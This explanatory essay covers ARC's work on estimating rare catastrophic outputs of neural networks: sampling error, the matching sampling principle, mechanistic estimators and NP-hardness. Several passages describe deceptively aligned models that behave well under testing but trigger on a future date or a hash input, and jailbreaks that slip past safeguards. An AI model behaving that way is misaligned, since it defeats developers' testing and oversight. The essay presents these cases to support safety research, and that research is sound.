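# Matching random sampling and gradient descent as standards for estimating neural-network behaviour

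## What is being estimated, and why might an inexact estimate be good enough?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights. A training process, usually some form of gradient descent, starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to improve the network's average score on a set of examples. A network with an excellent average score can still respond terribly to a few inputs that were rare or absent in training.

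The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that aims to align future machine-learning systems with human interests, studies how to estimate the frequency of such responses. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks in Berkeley, ARC is known as unusually theoretical for an AI safety organisation. Its researchers first proposed judging these estimates by two relative standards, one from random sampling and the other from the training process.

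### The catastrophe probability

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) usually uses an example from its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which Mark Xu wrote in September 2024. In the example, an engineer gives a powerful AI engineering assistant, M, a project description x, and M returns a suggested action, M(x). For some x, the suggestion might cause harm on a huge scale, such as the creation of a doomsday device. ARC reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian does something undesirable but not catastrophic in this sense.

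Two further ingredients turn the worry into a mathematical question. One is an input distribution D, which amounts to a procedure for generating project descriptions at random. The other is a catastrophe detector C, a program that reads the model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The catastrophe probability is then

p = P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

Since C returns only 0 or 1, p is also the average value of C(M(x)) over D. p depends on D as well as on M, so the same assistant can have a much larger p on an attacker's requests than on ordinary ones.

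The detector, C, would probably be an AI system too. By default, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagines a weaker but trusted model that gets more time than M and can question M about each part of a proposed action. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) suggests a panel of GPT-5 instances that investigate M's output together. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives a simpler example, in which "M writes buggy code" becomes a formal event by giving the code to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs, and recording whether the answer ends in "yes". For the estimation problem, ARC assumes a decent detector, although real ones may miss catastrophes or raise false alarms. It also assumes that it would be impractical for developers to run C on every output after release, because C may take far longer to run than M.

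A developer who could estimate p could compare two equally capable assistants and release the one with the lower p. More ambitiously, the developer could train a model to lower the estimate. Wu and Hilton point out that if the estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, gradient descent can reduce it directly. ARC's scheme runs two optimisations at once, one that adjusts D to make catastrophes more likely and one that adjusts M to make them less likely.

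Very small values of p matter partly because models handle so many requests. If p is 10⁻⁹ and requests arrive independently from D, a billion requests produce one catastrophe on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) also warn that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. Small values of p also matter because the inputs change. An event that almost never happens on the training distribution can become common once users or attackers send the model different inputs.

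### What adversarial training misses

The most common remedy for rare bad behaviour is adversarial training. A red team of people or programs searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves. Developers add those inputs to the training data and train the model until it handles them properly, and then the search starts again.

The method can only correct what the search finds. Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against another. Ordinary users come across inputs that the red team never considered, and attackers search for them deliberately, sometimes with more resources than the red team had. Users often "jailbreak" AI systems shortly after release, using specially built prompts to get around their safeguards.

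A worse case is a deceptively aligned model, which has harmful aims but behaves well while it believes it is being trained or tested. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that checks every input for clues to the current year. It does exactly what its developers want until 2032, then does something completely different. A red team could feed it newspaper articles with altered dates, but an intelligent model would probably notice that the rest of the text did not fit. A cleaner example is a model that changes its behaviour only on an input that hashes to a long string of zeros. Cryptographic hash functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, so the red team may have no feasible way to produce such an input.

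The red team needs less to estimate p, the probability of catastrophe, than to find an input that causes one. It needs only a distribution that contains a convincing input somewhere. The team does not know who will be president in 2032, so it randomises the name and other details that might reveal that a document is fake. Nearly all of the resulting documents look fake, but a few may be convincing by chance, and the model would act on those. The probability of catastrophe on this distribution is tiny but above zero, and an estimator that could detect it would show that the model is dangerous without anyone having to find a document that triggers it.

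An audience member asked Hilton why a probability under one chosen distribution should be informative about the inputs an adversary will pick. He answered that adversarial training has the same limitation, since it also requires somebody to think of plausible situations. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't remove the limitation. If D assigns no probability to the trigger, even a perfect estimate of p will be zero.

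### Estimating p from samples

The simplest way to estimate p is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws N inputs at random from D, runs the model and the detector on each, and reports the fraction of outputs that the detector labels 1.

The error of this method has a simple formula. Each label equals 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1−p, so its average is p. Its variance, meaning its average squared distance from that average, is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). Averaging N independent labels divides the variance by N. The reported fraction has no systematic tendency to come out too high or too low, so its mean squared error (the average squared distance between estimate and truth) is the same as its variance:

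mean squared error = p(1−p)/N.

If p = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the mean squared error is 0.0099/10,000, or about 10⁻⁶, and its square root is about 0.001. A typical run therefore gives an estimate between 0.9% and 1.1%. Halving the root-mean-square error takes four times as many samples. ARC writes the same relation with a tolerance ε, where 1/ε² samples give a mean squared error of ε² times the variance of a single label.

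For rare events, the formula gives a small typical error even when the estimate is uninformative. At p = 10⁻⁹, the same 10,000 samples have a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, but they will almost certainly include no catastrophe, so the estimate will be 0. As Wu and Hilton put it, once p falls well below 1/N, the sample average is nearly always 0 and can't be used to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

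### Estimating p from the weights

Monte Carlo sampling is a black-box method because it uses only the model's outputs. A white-box method also uses the model's weights and activations, the intermediate values the network computes. The distinction is not sharp. Hilton conceded that his team's "black-box" methods used gradients, which depend on the model's internals.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the possible gain with a toy case. Suppose that inspecting C shows it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, that the structure of M and D shows the conditions are independent, and that each holds with probability 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, enough to expect one hit for each condition, and multiplying the estimates gives 10⁻¹⁸.

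This simple example assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they had a common cause and always held together, p would be 10⁻⁶, and the product would be too low by a factor of a trillion. The accuracy of a white-box estimator therefore depends on how well it accounts for the relationships between parts of the model.

So far the white-box methods have also done worse than the better black-box ones in experiments. Wu and Hilton tested small language models of one, two and four layers, and defined a "catastrophe" as the model's top choice being a particular word or word fragment. Their best white-box method beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then reweights the results to correct for the change. ARC is interested in white-box methods because of cases like the hash function, where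 searching for examples is hopeless.

### How wrong can an estimate be?

Computing p exactly is intractable in general because the problem is at least NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. ARC therefore judges an estimator by comparing it with random sampling or gradient descent. Under the sampling standard, the estimator's squared error must be no larger than that of Monte Carlo sampling with the same amount of compute. Under the gradient-descent standard, the estimator must use all the information that the training process used to select the model, with an amount of compute comparable to training.

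Whether an inexact estimate is useful depends on its purpose. The Alignment Research Center argues that a rough one would be enough to catch deceptively aligned models. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a benign model will hardly ever take one by accident, whereas a deceptive model takes one deliberately. However good the deceptive model is at recognising tests, it will probably make occasional mistakes, which should give it a far higher probability p of catastrophic action than the benign model. The estimator would only have to detect that the deceptive model acts deliberately under some conditions, without working out how often the benign model does so by accident.

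Suppose p is 10⁻³⁰ for the benign model and 10⁻¹² for the deceptive one. An estimator that is wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction still tells them apart easily, but one that is always within 10⁻⁶ of the truth may give 0 for both. The argument therefore tolerates a large error as a multiple of p, while even a small fixed error can hide the difference between the models. For probabilities this small, Monte Carlo sampling at any feasible N can only offer a small fixed error.

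The argument also depends on the detector, C. If harmless outputs trigger C once in a billion inputs, p will be about 10⁻⁹ for both models and the difference between them will disappear. Wu and Hilton therefore want a very strict definition of catastrophe, one that a model could not meet by accident.

The direction of an error also matters. Underestimates can miss real failures, and Parulekar and Liu observe that overestimates can raise false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place. Training against the estimate is probably the hardest use, because the optimisation will favour any model whose estimate is too low. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by one of its researchers, therefore calls for an estimator that is "adversarially robust".

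### How ARC arrived at the two standards

The proposal grew out of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which examined a common way to estimate quantities when proof or exact calculation is out of reach. When we know nothing about how X and Y relate, we estimate the average of XY by multiplying the averages of X and Y. The paper's leading example is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, the expected number of pairs below N is about N/(ln N)².

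Such an estimate can be revised. For example, the same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until one notices that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. Christiano and colleagues distinguished this method from Monte Carlo simulation because the estimate comes from a reason why the answer should be what it is, rather than from counting many twin primes and extrapolating. They proposed to formalise the practice as a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess. They listed properties it should have, but knew of no estimator that had them all.

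The Alignment Research Center (ARC) continued the formal theory in 2023, and its *Research update* on that work discusses how heuristic estimators might help people understand neural networks. The 2024 post on tail risk then made p the target and proposed following the distribution of activations through a network layer by layer, from D to the detector's output. Accurate estimates were out of reach in general, so the hope was for estimates "competitive with the AI system or the training process". The post reasons that because training selected this particular model, at least one process that takes no more compute than training has the information about how the model came to be selected. A second process running in parallel might use the same information to produce an estimate. The gradient-descent standard comes from this hope.

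The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains that its researchers wanted estimates that reason from a model's structure, but until 2025 had no benchmark for calling a method good enough. That year they adopted random sampling as a benchmark they could check by experiment or by proof. They conjectured that an estimator given a suitable description of the model's structure can always match sampling, and named this claim the matching sampling principle. They also moved to easier test cases. Hilton reported that by October 2025 the team had gone from language models back to small networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to find.

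The later overview combines the two ideas in one plan. Developers would monitor training for structure as it enters the model and convert that structure into advice for a matching-sampling estimator. They would then use the estimator to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and the Alignment Research Center proposes that they optimise the model to lower that estimate.

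## What does it mean for an estimator to be as good as random sampling?

To turn the error formula for Monte Carlo sampling into a standard for other estimators, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to decide what information an estimator receives, how long it may run, and how to stop it from simply taking samples. The resulting conjecture is called the matching sampling principle (MSP). ARC gives two versions of it because the simpler one has a loophole.

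### A first version

The statement merges the model and the catastrophe detector into a single function, M_θ. M is the architecture (the fixed plan of layers and connections), and θ is the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). M_θ takes a string of n bits and returns a real number. The estimator tries to find the average output over all 2ⁿ strings, each equally likely.

Using random bits as input loses little generality, even though they look nothing like the requests people send to an AI system. M_θ can begin with a generator that turns the bits into a realistic input, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture of an animal, and pass the result to the rest of the network.

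An estimator G receives θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every architecture has such a G, and that every θ has a π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, so that for every ε > 0:

- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), where Time(M_θ) is the time one run of the network takes and O means "up to a constant factor";
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ], where E is the average over inputs and Var the variance;
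- G is mechanistic.

Suppose the output is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 1/4. At ε = 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its squared error may be at most 0.0001 × 0.25, so its error may be at most 0.005. Ten thousand random samples would typically do equally well. As the outside critique *ARC's research agenda* points out, G has to match sampling in speed as well as accuracy. Without the time limit, G could run the network on all 2ⁿ inputs and return the exact average.

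The order of the choices matters too. A single G must work for every network with a given architecture, so facts about a particular network have to go into π. The explanation π is chosen with full knowledge of θ but before ε is known, so the same π must support both rough and precise estimates.

ARC limits the length of π partly because it hopes to learn π alongside θ during training, which would take too much computation if π were much larger than the network. It also believes that the structure of any object can be described in about as much space as the object itself, and that an object with far more independent structure than that would be an "outrageous coincidence".

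### The loophole and the repair

The limits on time and error don't stop someone from writing the number E[M_θ] into π. G could then copy the number out almost instantly and with no error. This explanation would be short, but it would contain nothing about how the network works.

ARC handles copying by changing the mathematics, although one could instead object that copying is not mechanistic. It reasons that an estimator with a real description of a network's structure should be able to answer many questions about the network, as long as nobody picks the questions to be difficult. In the repaired version, M_θ therefore takes a context c as well as the old input x, and G has to estimate the average over x for a context drawn at random after π is complete. For the engineering assistant, c might be the kind of project and x the remaining details, so G would estimate the catastrophe rate for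 a random kind of project.

The new error limit averages over contexts:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The time limit, the length limit and the mechanistic requirement do not change. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center support this version, which Hilton called a "bold conjecture".

When the context is long, a list of answers no longer fits in π. A 100-bit context allows about 10³⁰ different questions, but even for a network with a trillion parameters, π can hold only trillions of numbers. A 10-bit context allows only 1,024 questions, so a list of the answers still fits. The repaired principle is therefore demanding only for architectures with long contexts.

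Because the error is averaged over c, G can also be very wrong in some contexts. Suppose the output variance is 1/4 in every context and ε is again 0.01. If G is off by 0.5 in one context out of 10,000 and exactly right in the others, its average squared error is 0.25/10,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is just within the limit.

Requiring accuracy for every c would close this gap, but ARC considers that too strong a requirement. An architecture could treat c as a computer program and run it on x. G would then have to estimate the average output of any program, including those written to be as hard to analyse as possible, and π could not help because it cannot depend on c.

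If the program is encoded in θ instead, the principle covers even the hardest programs, because π may then depend on the program. ARC notes that solving this case, with programs stopped after a million steps, would solve all the others, because any network M_θ is itself a program. That program is longer than θ only by the fixed amount needed to describe the architecture.

The claim is strong even for random programs. As ε shrinks to zero, the average error over all contexts must also shrink to zero, which can only happen if the error shrinks for every program. This case has no θ and therefore no π, so G would probably have to search for structure by itself.

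The repaired principle only says that a suitable π exists; the train-and-explain version adds an algorithm that has to find it during training.

### Does "sampling" include the cleverer kinds?

Monte Carlo is the crudest sampling method, and importance sampling often does much better on rare events. Hilton said the strongest forms of the conjecture would require an estimator to outperform any sampling method.

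The principle already comes close to this, because the "network" can itself be a sampler. Let x be the random numbers that some sophisticated sampler uses, and let M′_θ(x) be the estimate it produces from them. If the sampler is right on average, M′_θ has the same average as M_θ, and its variance is the sampler's mean squared error. Applied to M′_θ with ε = 1, the principle requires a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as one run of the sampler and has an error no larger than the sampler's.

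The Alignment Research Center uses a similar construction to remove ε from the statement. A function that runs the network on m random inputs and returns the average output has 1/m of the original variance, so matching one run of this function is the same as setting ε² = 1/m. The reduction is not quite complete, because a single estimator would have to work for every m.

### What "mechanistic" means

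Monte Carlo sampling meets the time limit and, on average over its random draws, the error limit. Without the mechanistic requirement, the principle would be trivially true, because sampling itself would satisfy it. Nearly all of the principle's content therefore depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined.

Loosely, ARC means that G should deduce its estimate from the structure of the network. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard thesis based on work at ARC, describes deductive reasoning as using structural properties of an expression to infer its other properties, and inductive reasoning as observing a property in a few cases and extending it to similar ones. A circuit's definition determines general facts about it, which in turn determine its outputs. Deduction follows that order, while induction uses some of the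 outputs to infer a presumed general fact, then uses that fact to predict the unchecked outputs.

Sampling and mechanistic estimation can give different estimates from the same data. Suppose π contains only a simple argument that the average output of M_θ should be 0, and G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would return 1. According to the Alignment Research Center, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ for n-bit inputs, which is about 0.0001 when n is 20. It corrects its value for the 100 inputs it has checked and keeps 0 for the rest, because it has no structural reason to connect the rest to those 100.

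Wu treats the same case with a default of 1/2. If the checked outputs are y₁ to y₁₀₀, the estimate is

(½(2ⁿ − 100) + y₁ + … + y₁₀₀)/2ⁿ,

which stays very close to 1/2 for large n whatever the outputs were.

A hundred ones in a row are excellent evidence that most of a network's outputs are 1, so a statistician would find it perverse to forbid that inference. ARC doesn't dispute the evidence. It calls sampling a powerful tool, and a random sample is representative with high probability whatever the network is doing. ARC forbids the inference because it expects that a method that has to find reasons will do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure.

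The error limit also rules out an estimate of 100/2ⁿ from G when the true value is 1. If the output is 1 on every input, its variance is zero, so the limit allows no error, however large ε is. A single sample gives the exact answer in this case. G can match that only if π contains the reason the output never changes, and ARC believes that a short explanation of this would exist.

### A working rule, and where it strains

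Mike Winer's 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center gives a working rule instead of a definition. Under this rule, an estimator must never assume that input-output behaviour it has not observed resembles behaviour it has observed. The rule applies to every object the estimator studies, not just the whole model.

Low loss on 100 random inputs is therefore no reason to expect low average loss, nor is a correlation between two neurons in layers 6 and 8 on 100 samples a reason to think they are correlated in general. Winer keeps the ban even when the samples come from a description of layer 4 that the estimator worked out mechanistically. Otherwise, one could build a very complicated object from the model by legitimate steps, sample it, and call the result mechanistic.

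Winer connects this strictness with deception. He describes mechanistic work as breaking a large and frightening object into pieces that cannot conspire. He warns that small pieces are not enough, because no single neuron is deceptive and checking each neuron separately would find nothing wrong. The pieces should also be independent, and many of ARC's algorithms add up terms treated as uncorrelated.

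The rule allows randomness. Winer's example is estimating the average of the Liouville function λ(i) over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. The function is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find +1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480. The values add up to 40, and a sampler divides by 1,000 to get 0.04. A mechanistic estimator may assume that +1 and −1 are equally common and that different values are uncorrelated. It then divides the same total by 2³⁰ to get about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

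The two estimates differ only in their divisor. The second is mechanistic whether the 1,000 numbers are the first thousand or a random selection, because the random choice only determines which numbers to check. It is also much better in this example. If the values behave like a billion independent coin flips, the true average will typically be within about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of zero. Mathematicians have not proved that the values behave this way, though Winer notes that the independence assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

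Avoiding randomness does not make an algorithm mechanistic either. Wu points to pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short seed into a long string believed to be indistinguishable from random bits by any efficient test. A sampler that runs through all the seeds and averages the results uses no randomness, but it still generalises from observed cases and provides no reason for the result. ARC's quick test, whether an algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, is therefore only a rough guide, as ARC acknowledges.

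The rule is hard to apply in some cases. For example, one mechanistic method models the activations in each layer as a bell-shaped distribution. To compute how their correlations change through a layer, it needs a two-dimensional integral with no closed formula. Wu would accept a numerical approximation, even one that uses Monte Carlo, because an algorithm can cover nearly all of a two-dimensional space, leaving little to generalise about. Winer's rule seems to forbid this, since it makes no exception for small objects. One could reply that the function in the integral is smooth, which is a structural reason for neighbouring points to have similar values. That argument would justify a regular grid of points more easily than random ones.

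With real data, the distribution of inputs has to be measured. Analysing a network's weights can't tell us, for example, how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice. Winer would allow an estimator to learn this distribution from samples as long as it treats the model mechanistically. Training has shaped the model to look good to its developers, possibly by fooling them, but nobody has optimised users' habits in that way unless an attacker has poisoned the data.

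### Why there should be a reason for every discrepancy

Random sampling works on any function, but a mechanistic estimator does not use it. The hope that such an estimator can still match sampling rests on the idea that if a network differs from a naive estimate by more than chance would allow, some feature of its structure must be responsible, and π can describe that feature.

The Alignment Research Center imagines a Boolean circuit, a network of logical gates, with 100 input bits. Mean propagation, a simple method that treats the inputs of each gate as independent, estimates that the circuit outputs 1 half the time. The true frequency is 49%. An estimate from ten thousand random samples has a typical error of half a percentage point, which is just small enough to detect the one-point difference.

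One possible cause is that gates share an input. The circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) outputs 1 only if all three bits are 1, so its average is 1/8. Mean propagation gives each bracket an average of 1/4 and multiplies the two to get 1/16, because it treats the brackets as independent even though both contain x₂. If π identifies the shared bit, G can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

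The output may also depend only on the first 10 bits, with the circuit outputting 1 on about 49% of their 1,024 combinations by chance. π can still specify that the other 90 bits have no effect, so G can check all 1,024 combinations with about a tenth of the sampler's compute.

Wu's problem of estimating the number of Sudoku grids shows how much a missing piece of structure can matter. In a 9 × 9 Sudoku grid, every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit once. Treating all 27 constraints as independent gives an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ grids, which is absurd, although the reasoning is deductive. Starting from grids whose boxes are already correct, and treating the 18 row and column constraints as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

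Much of the remaining gap comes from counting constraints that already follow from the others. Three boxes side by side contain each digit three times, so if two of the rows running through them are correct, the third must be too. The same holds for columns, so 6 of the 18 constraints are redundant. Dropping them raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹. This closes 15 of the nearly 18 orders of magnitude, though the estimate is still too low by a factor of a few hundred.

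Wu relates this hope to the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The principle doesn't cover mild surprises. The first 100,000 digits of π include more odd digits than even ones, but this needs no explanation, because the same would be true of a random sequence about half the time.

Chebyshev's bias is a stranger case. For almost every n, more of the first n primes leave remainder 3 than remainder 1 when divided by 4. The order reverses only once up to n = 10,000, and Wu estimates that the chance of this would be about 1% if the remainders were random. Mathematicians have since found a heuristic explanation for the bias, but their only proofs depend on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

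These examples make the intuition plausible but do not prove it. Wu quotes Eric Neyman of ARC, who found that some researchers share the intuition and others do not, and that such an informal claim is hard to argue about.

The principle also covers every θ, including any picked because its average output happens to be unusual. Suppose each θ effectively produces an independent random table of outputs. A θ of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and the most extreme would have an average about 37 times as far from one half as a typical one, with no structure to explain the difference. The Alignment Research Center allows π to include the bare claim that θ is an extreme case, even though G cannot verify it, and concedes that this fits a little awkwardly with the idea that π describes only structure.

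If explanations had to be verifiable, G would take about |θ| times as long to run, where |θ| is the length of θ. ARC doubts that such a long running time would be feasible in practice. (The square of 37 is about 1,400, so the squared deviation grows roughly in line with the 1,000 bits.)

### Why the target is only to match sampling

Although structure is very useful, ARC did not conjecture that mechanistic estimators always beat sampling by a wide margin. The circuit with 10 relevant bits illustrates why. Suppose its outputs on the 1,024 combinations of those bits are like independent coin flips, and G has time to check only 512 of them.

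G uses the true values for the combinations it has checked and 1/2 for the rest. Each unseen output is either 0 or 1, so its squared distance from 1/2 is 1/4. Since the 512 unseen outputs are independent, their sum has a variance of 512/4 = 128. Dividing the sum by 1,024 to get an average divides the variance by 1,024², so the mean squared error is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. A sampler that draws 512 combinations at random, with repeats allowed, has a mean squared error of (1/4)/512, or about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴.

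G's squared error is therefore a quarter of random sampling's. A factor of two comes from not checking the same combination twice, and another factor of two comes from setting the unseen outputs to 1/2 instead of assuming that they resemble the rest. No estimator can do better with 512 checks, because the other 512 outputs are unpredictable. Random sampling could match G's error with four times as many samples, and constant factors of that size don't matter under the MSP's time limit.

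The margin depends on how many combinations G has time to check:

| Combinations checked | Squared error of G | Squared error of sampling | Sampling error ÷ G's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 65 |
| 128 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 9 |
| 512 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 |
| 896 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | no limit |

With few checks, G does well because 1/2 is already a good estimate, while the sampler has no initial estimate. With 1,024 checks, G has the exact answer, while the sampler is still drawing inputs it has already checked. Their accuracy is closest between these extremes, when G can check a substantial share of the unstructured part but not all of it. The Alignment Research Center expects many networks to have such a range of ε, so a principle that covers every network and every ε cannot guarantee more than matching the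 sampler.

For trained networks, which have a lot of structure, ARC hopes for much more. It expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling everywhere to beat it substantially on these networks, at least when ε is not tiny. This does not follow from the time and error limits, since Monte Carlo sampling matches itself on every network and beats itself on none. The expectation depends on G being mechanistic, and on the idea that an estimator forced to use structure in the hard cases will profit from it in the easy ones. (Whether a match would be any use for events too rare to appear in a sample is a separate question.)

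### Can anyone test a principle with an undefined term?

A critic could object that ARC's conjecture depends entirely on the word "mechanistic", which ARC cannot define. Others could deny that an estimator was mechanistic even if it met the time and error limits, and ARC could answer a claimed proof that no such estimator exists by saying that the proof used the wrong definition.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that the statement is not fully formal, but says its researchers have firm enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for it to be "formal enough to guide our research". When an audience member asked Hilton what "mechanistic" meant, he said that very few edge cases were left, and that the team could confidently classify most algorithms by asking whether they ever use inductive reasoning. He admitted that outsiders could not yet apply the definition themselves. Agreement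 within a single team is weak evidence that a concept is clear, and two people who have worked at ARC seem to disagree about how to classify the two-dimensional integral, for example.

The time and error limits, however, are precise, and anyone can check a particular algorithm against them. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks built from successive layers. The theorem concerns the average error over random weights, in the limit of very wide layers.

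Such checks can also go against ARC. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that roughly match or beat sampling on several problems, and one, for a quantity called the permanent of a random matrix, that falls further behind sampling. The update also shows how ARC applies the undefined word in practice. One step requires a simplified stand-in for a complicated function, and ARC does not allow a list of the function's values at random points to serve as that stand-in.

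A failure like the one on permanents counts only against the algorithm that failed, because the principle is only that a good estimator exists, and somebody may still find it. To refute the principle, a critic would have to show that every mechanistic estimator fails on some architecture, which is hard without a definition of "mechanistic". Nobody can prove that all algorithms fail, because Monte Carlo sampling meets the time and error limits on average. Proving that all deterministic algorithms fail would not be enough, because a mechanistic estimator may choose at random what to inspect. Hilton said that a formal definition would make the team's work much easier and that looking for one is a big part of the project, though he thought the project might succeed without one.

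## Does the sampling standard escape the hardness results?

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by turning a known hard problem into it. For the catastrophe probability p, a suitable hard problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. The formula consists of clauses joined by AND, and each clause joins up to three literals with OR. A literal is a variable, such as x₁, or its negation, ¬x₁. #3-SAT is the problem of counting the assignments that make the formula true.

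3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For 3-SAT, the proof is a satisfying assignment. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, because a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. A problem at least this hard is called NP-hard. The corresponding term for counting problems is #P-hard, and #3-SAT is #P-hard.

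### A network that misbehaves when a formula is true

A small network can evaluate a formula. It represents true as 1 and false as 0, so ¬x is 1 − x. Its only non-linear operation is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For a clause with literals a, b and c, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one literal is true and 0 when all three are false. If C now stands for the number of clauses and s for the number of true ones, then ReLU(s − C + 1) is 1 when every clause is true and 0 otherwise.

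Suppose an output of 1 is a catastrophe and coin flips determine the n inputs. The probability of catastrophe, p, is then the fraction of the 2ⁿ possible assignments that make the formula true. Anyone who could always tell whether p is above zero could solve 3-SAT. The Alignment Research Center uses the same analogy of an AI system that acts catastrophically exactly when its input satisfies a particular formula.

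The same obstacle affects network verification, which tries to prove that no input in a continuous range gives a forbidden output. If each xᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1, the construction above no longer works, because two literals with value 1/2 add up to a true clause. Subtracting a penalty of min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) for each input before the last ReLU fixes this. The penalty is zero only at 0 and 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1). The output can now reach 1 only if the formula has a satisfying assignment, so it is NP-hard to decide whether a small ReLU network can produce a given output.

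### Exact, relative and additive accuracy

Estimating p can be very hard or very easy, depending on the kind of error allowed. Multiplying the exact value of p by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments, so computing p exactly is #P-hard.

A guarantee on relative error is hardly easier to achieve. An algorithm that always returned a number within a factor of 1,000 of p would have to return 0 when p is 0 and a positive number when p is positive, so it would solve 3-SAT. The same argument applies to a looser factor, such as a million.

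Additive error is much easier to control. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of N independent outputs between 0 and 1 is more than ε from the true average with probability at most 2exp(−2Nε²). For ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of one in a thousand, about 38,000 runs are enough, regardless of how many variables the formula has.

| Guarantee on the estimate | Worst-case difficulty | What it would reveal about a formula |
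|---|---|---|
| Equal to p | #P-hard | How many assignments satisfy it |
| Within a fixed factor of p (relative error) | NP-hard | Whether any assignment satisfies it |
| Within ε of p (additive error) | Easy with random samples, about 1/ε² runs | Roughly what share of assignments satisfy it |

The sampling standard is a little stricter than a fixed additive error, because its limit on the squared error, ε²p(1−p), shrinks with p. But meeting it still doesn't require solving 3-SAT. Suppose a formula has one satisfying assignment out of 2ⁿ, so p = 2⁻ⁿ. An estimator that returns 0 has a squared error of p², which is within the limit as long as p is below about ε². So 0 is acceptable both for this formula and for one with no satisfying assignment.

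The limit separates the two formulas only when ε² falls below about 2⁻ⁿ. At that accuracy, the estimator has time for 2ⁿ runs, enough to try every assignment. With 100 variables, that means about 10³⁰ runs, so nobody could do enough of them to get the extra accuracy.

Worst-case hardness can't rule out the accuracy that ARC asks for, because Monte Carlo sampling already achieves it on average. The matching sampling principle (MSP) could still fail because of its mechanistic requirement.

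### Estimating from the clauses

A mechanistic estimator has to work from the formula itself. The Alignment Research Center gives an example with three clauses and five variables:

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₅) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ x₅),

where ∨ means OR and ∧ means AND. A clause with three different variables is false for only one of the eight settings of those variables, so it is true with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, the whole formula would be true with probability (7/8)³ ≈ 0.670.

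The true value is lower. Each clause is false on 4 of the 32 assignments, and no two clauses are false together. For example, the first is false only if x₃ is true, and the second only if x₃ is false. The three clauses therefore rule out 12 assignments. The other 20 satisfy the formula, so p = 20/32 = 0.625.

The estimate is too high for this formula, but it equals the average of p over random signs. To randomize the signs, we keep the same variables in each clause and flip a separate fair coin for each literal to decide whether to negate it. For any given assignment, each literal is then true with probability 1/2 and each clause with probability 7/8. The coin flips for different clauses are independent, so the assignment satisfies a formula of C clauses with probability (7/8)^C. This holds for every assignment, so the average of p is also (7/8)^C.

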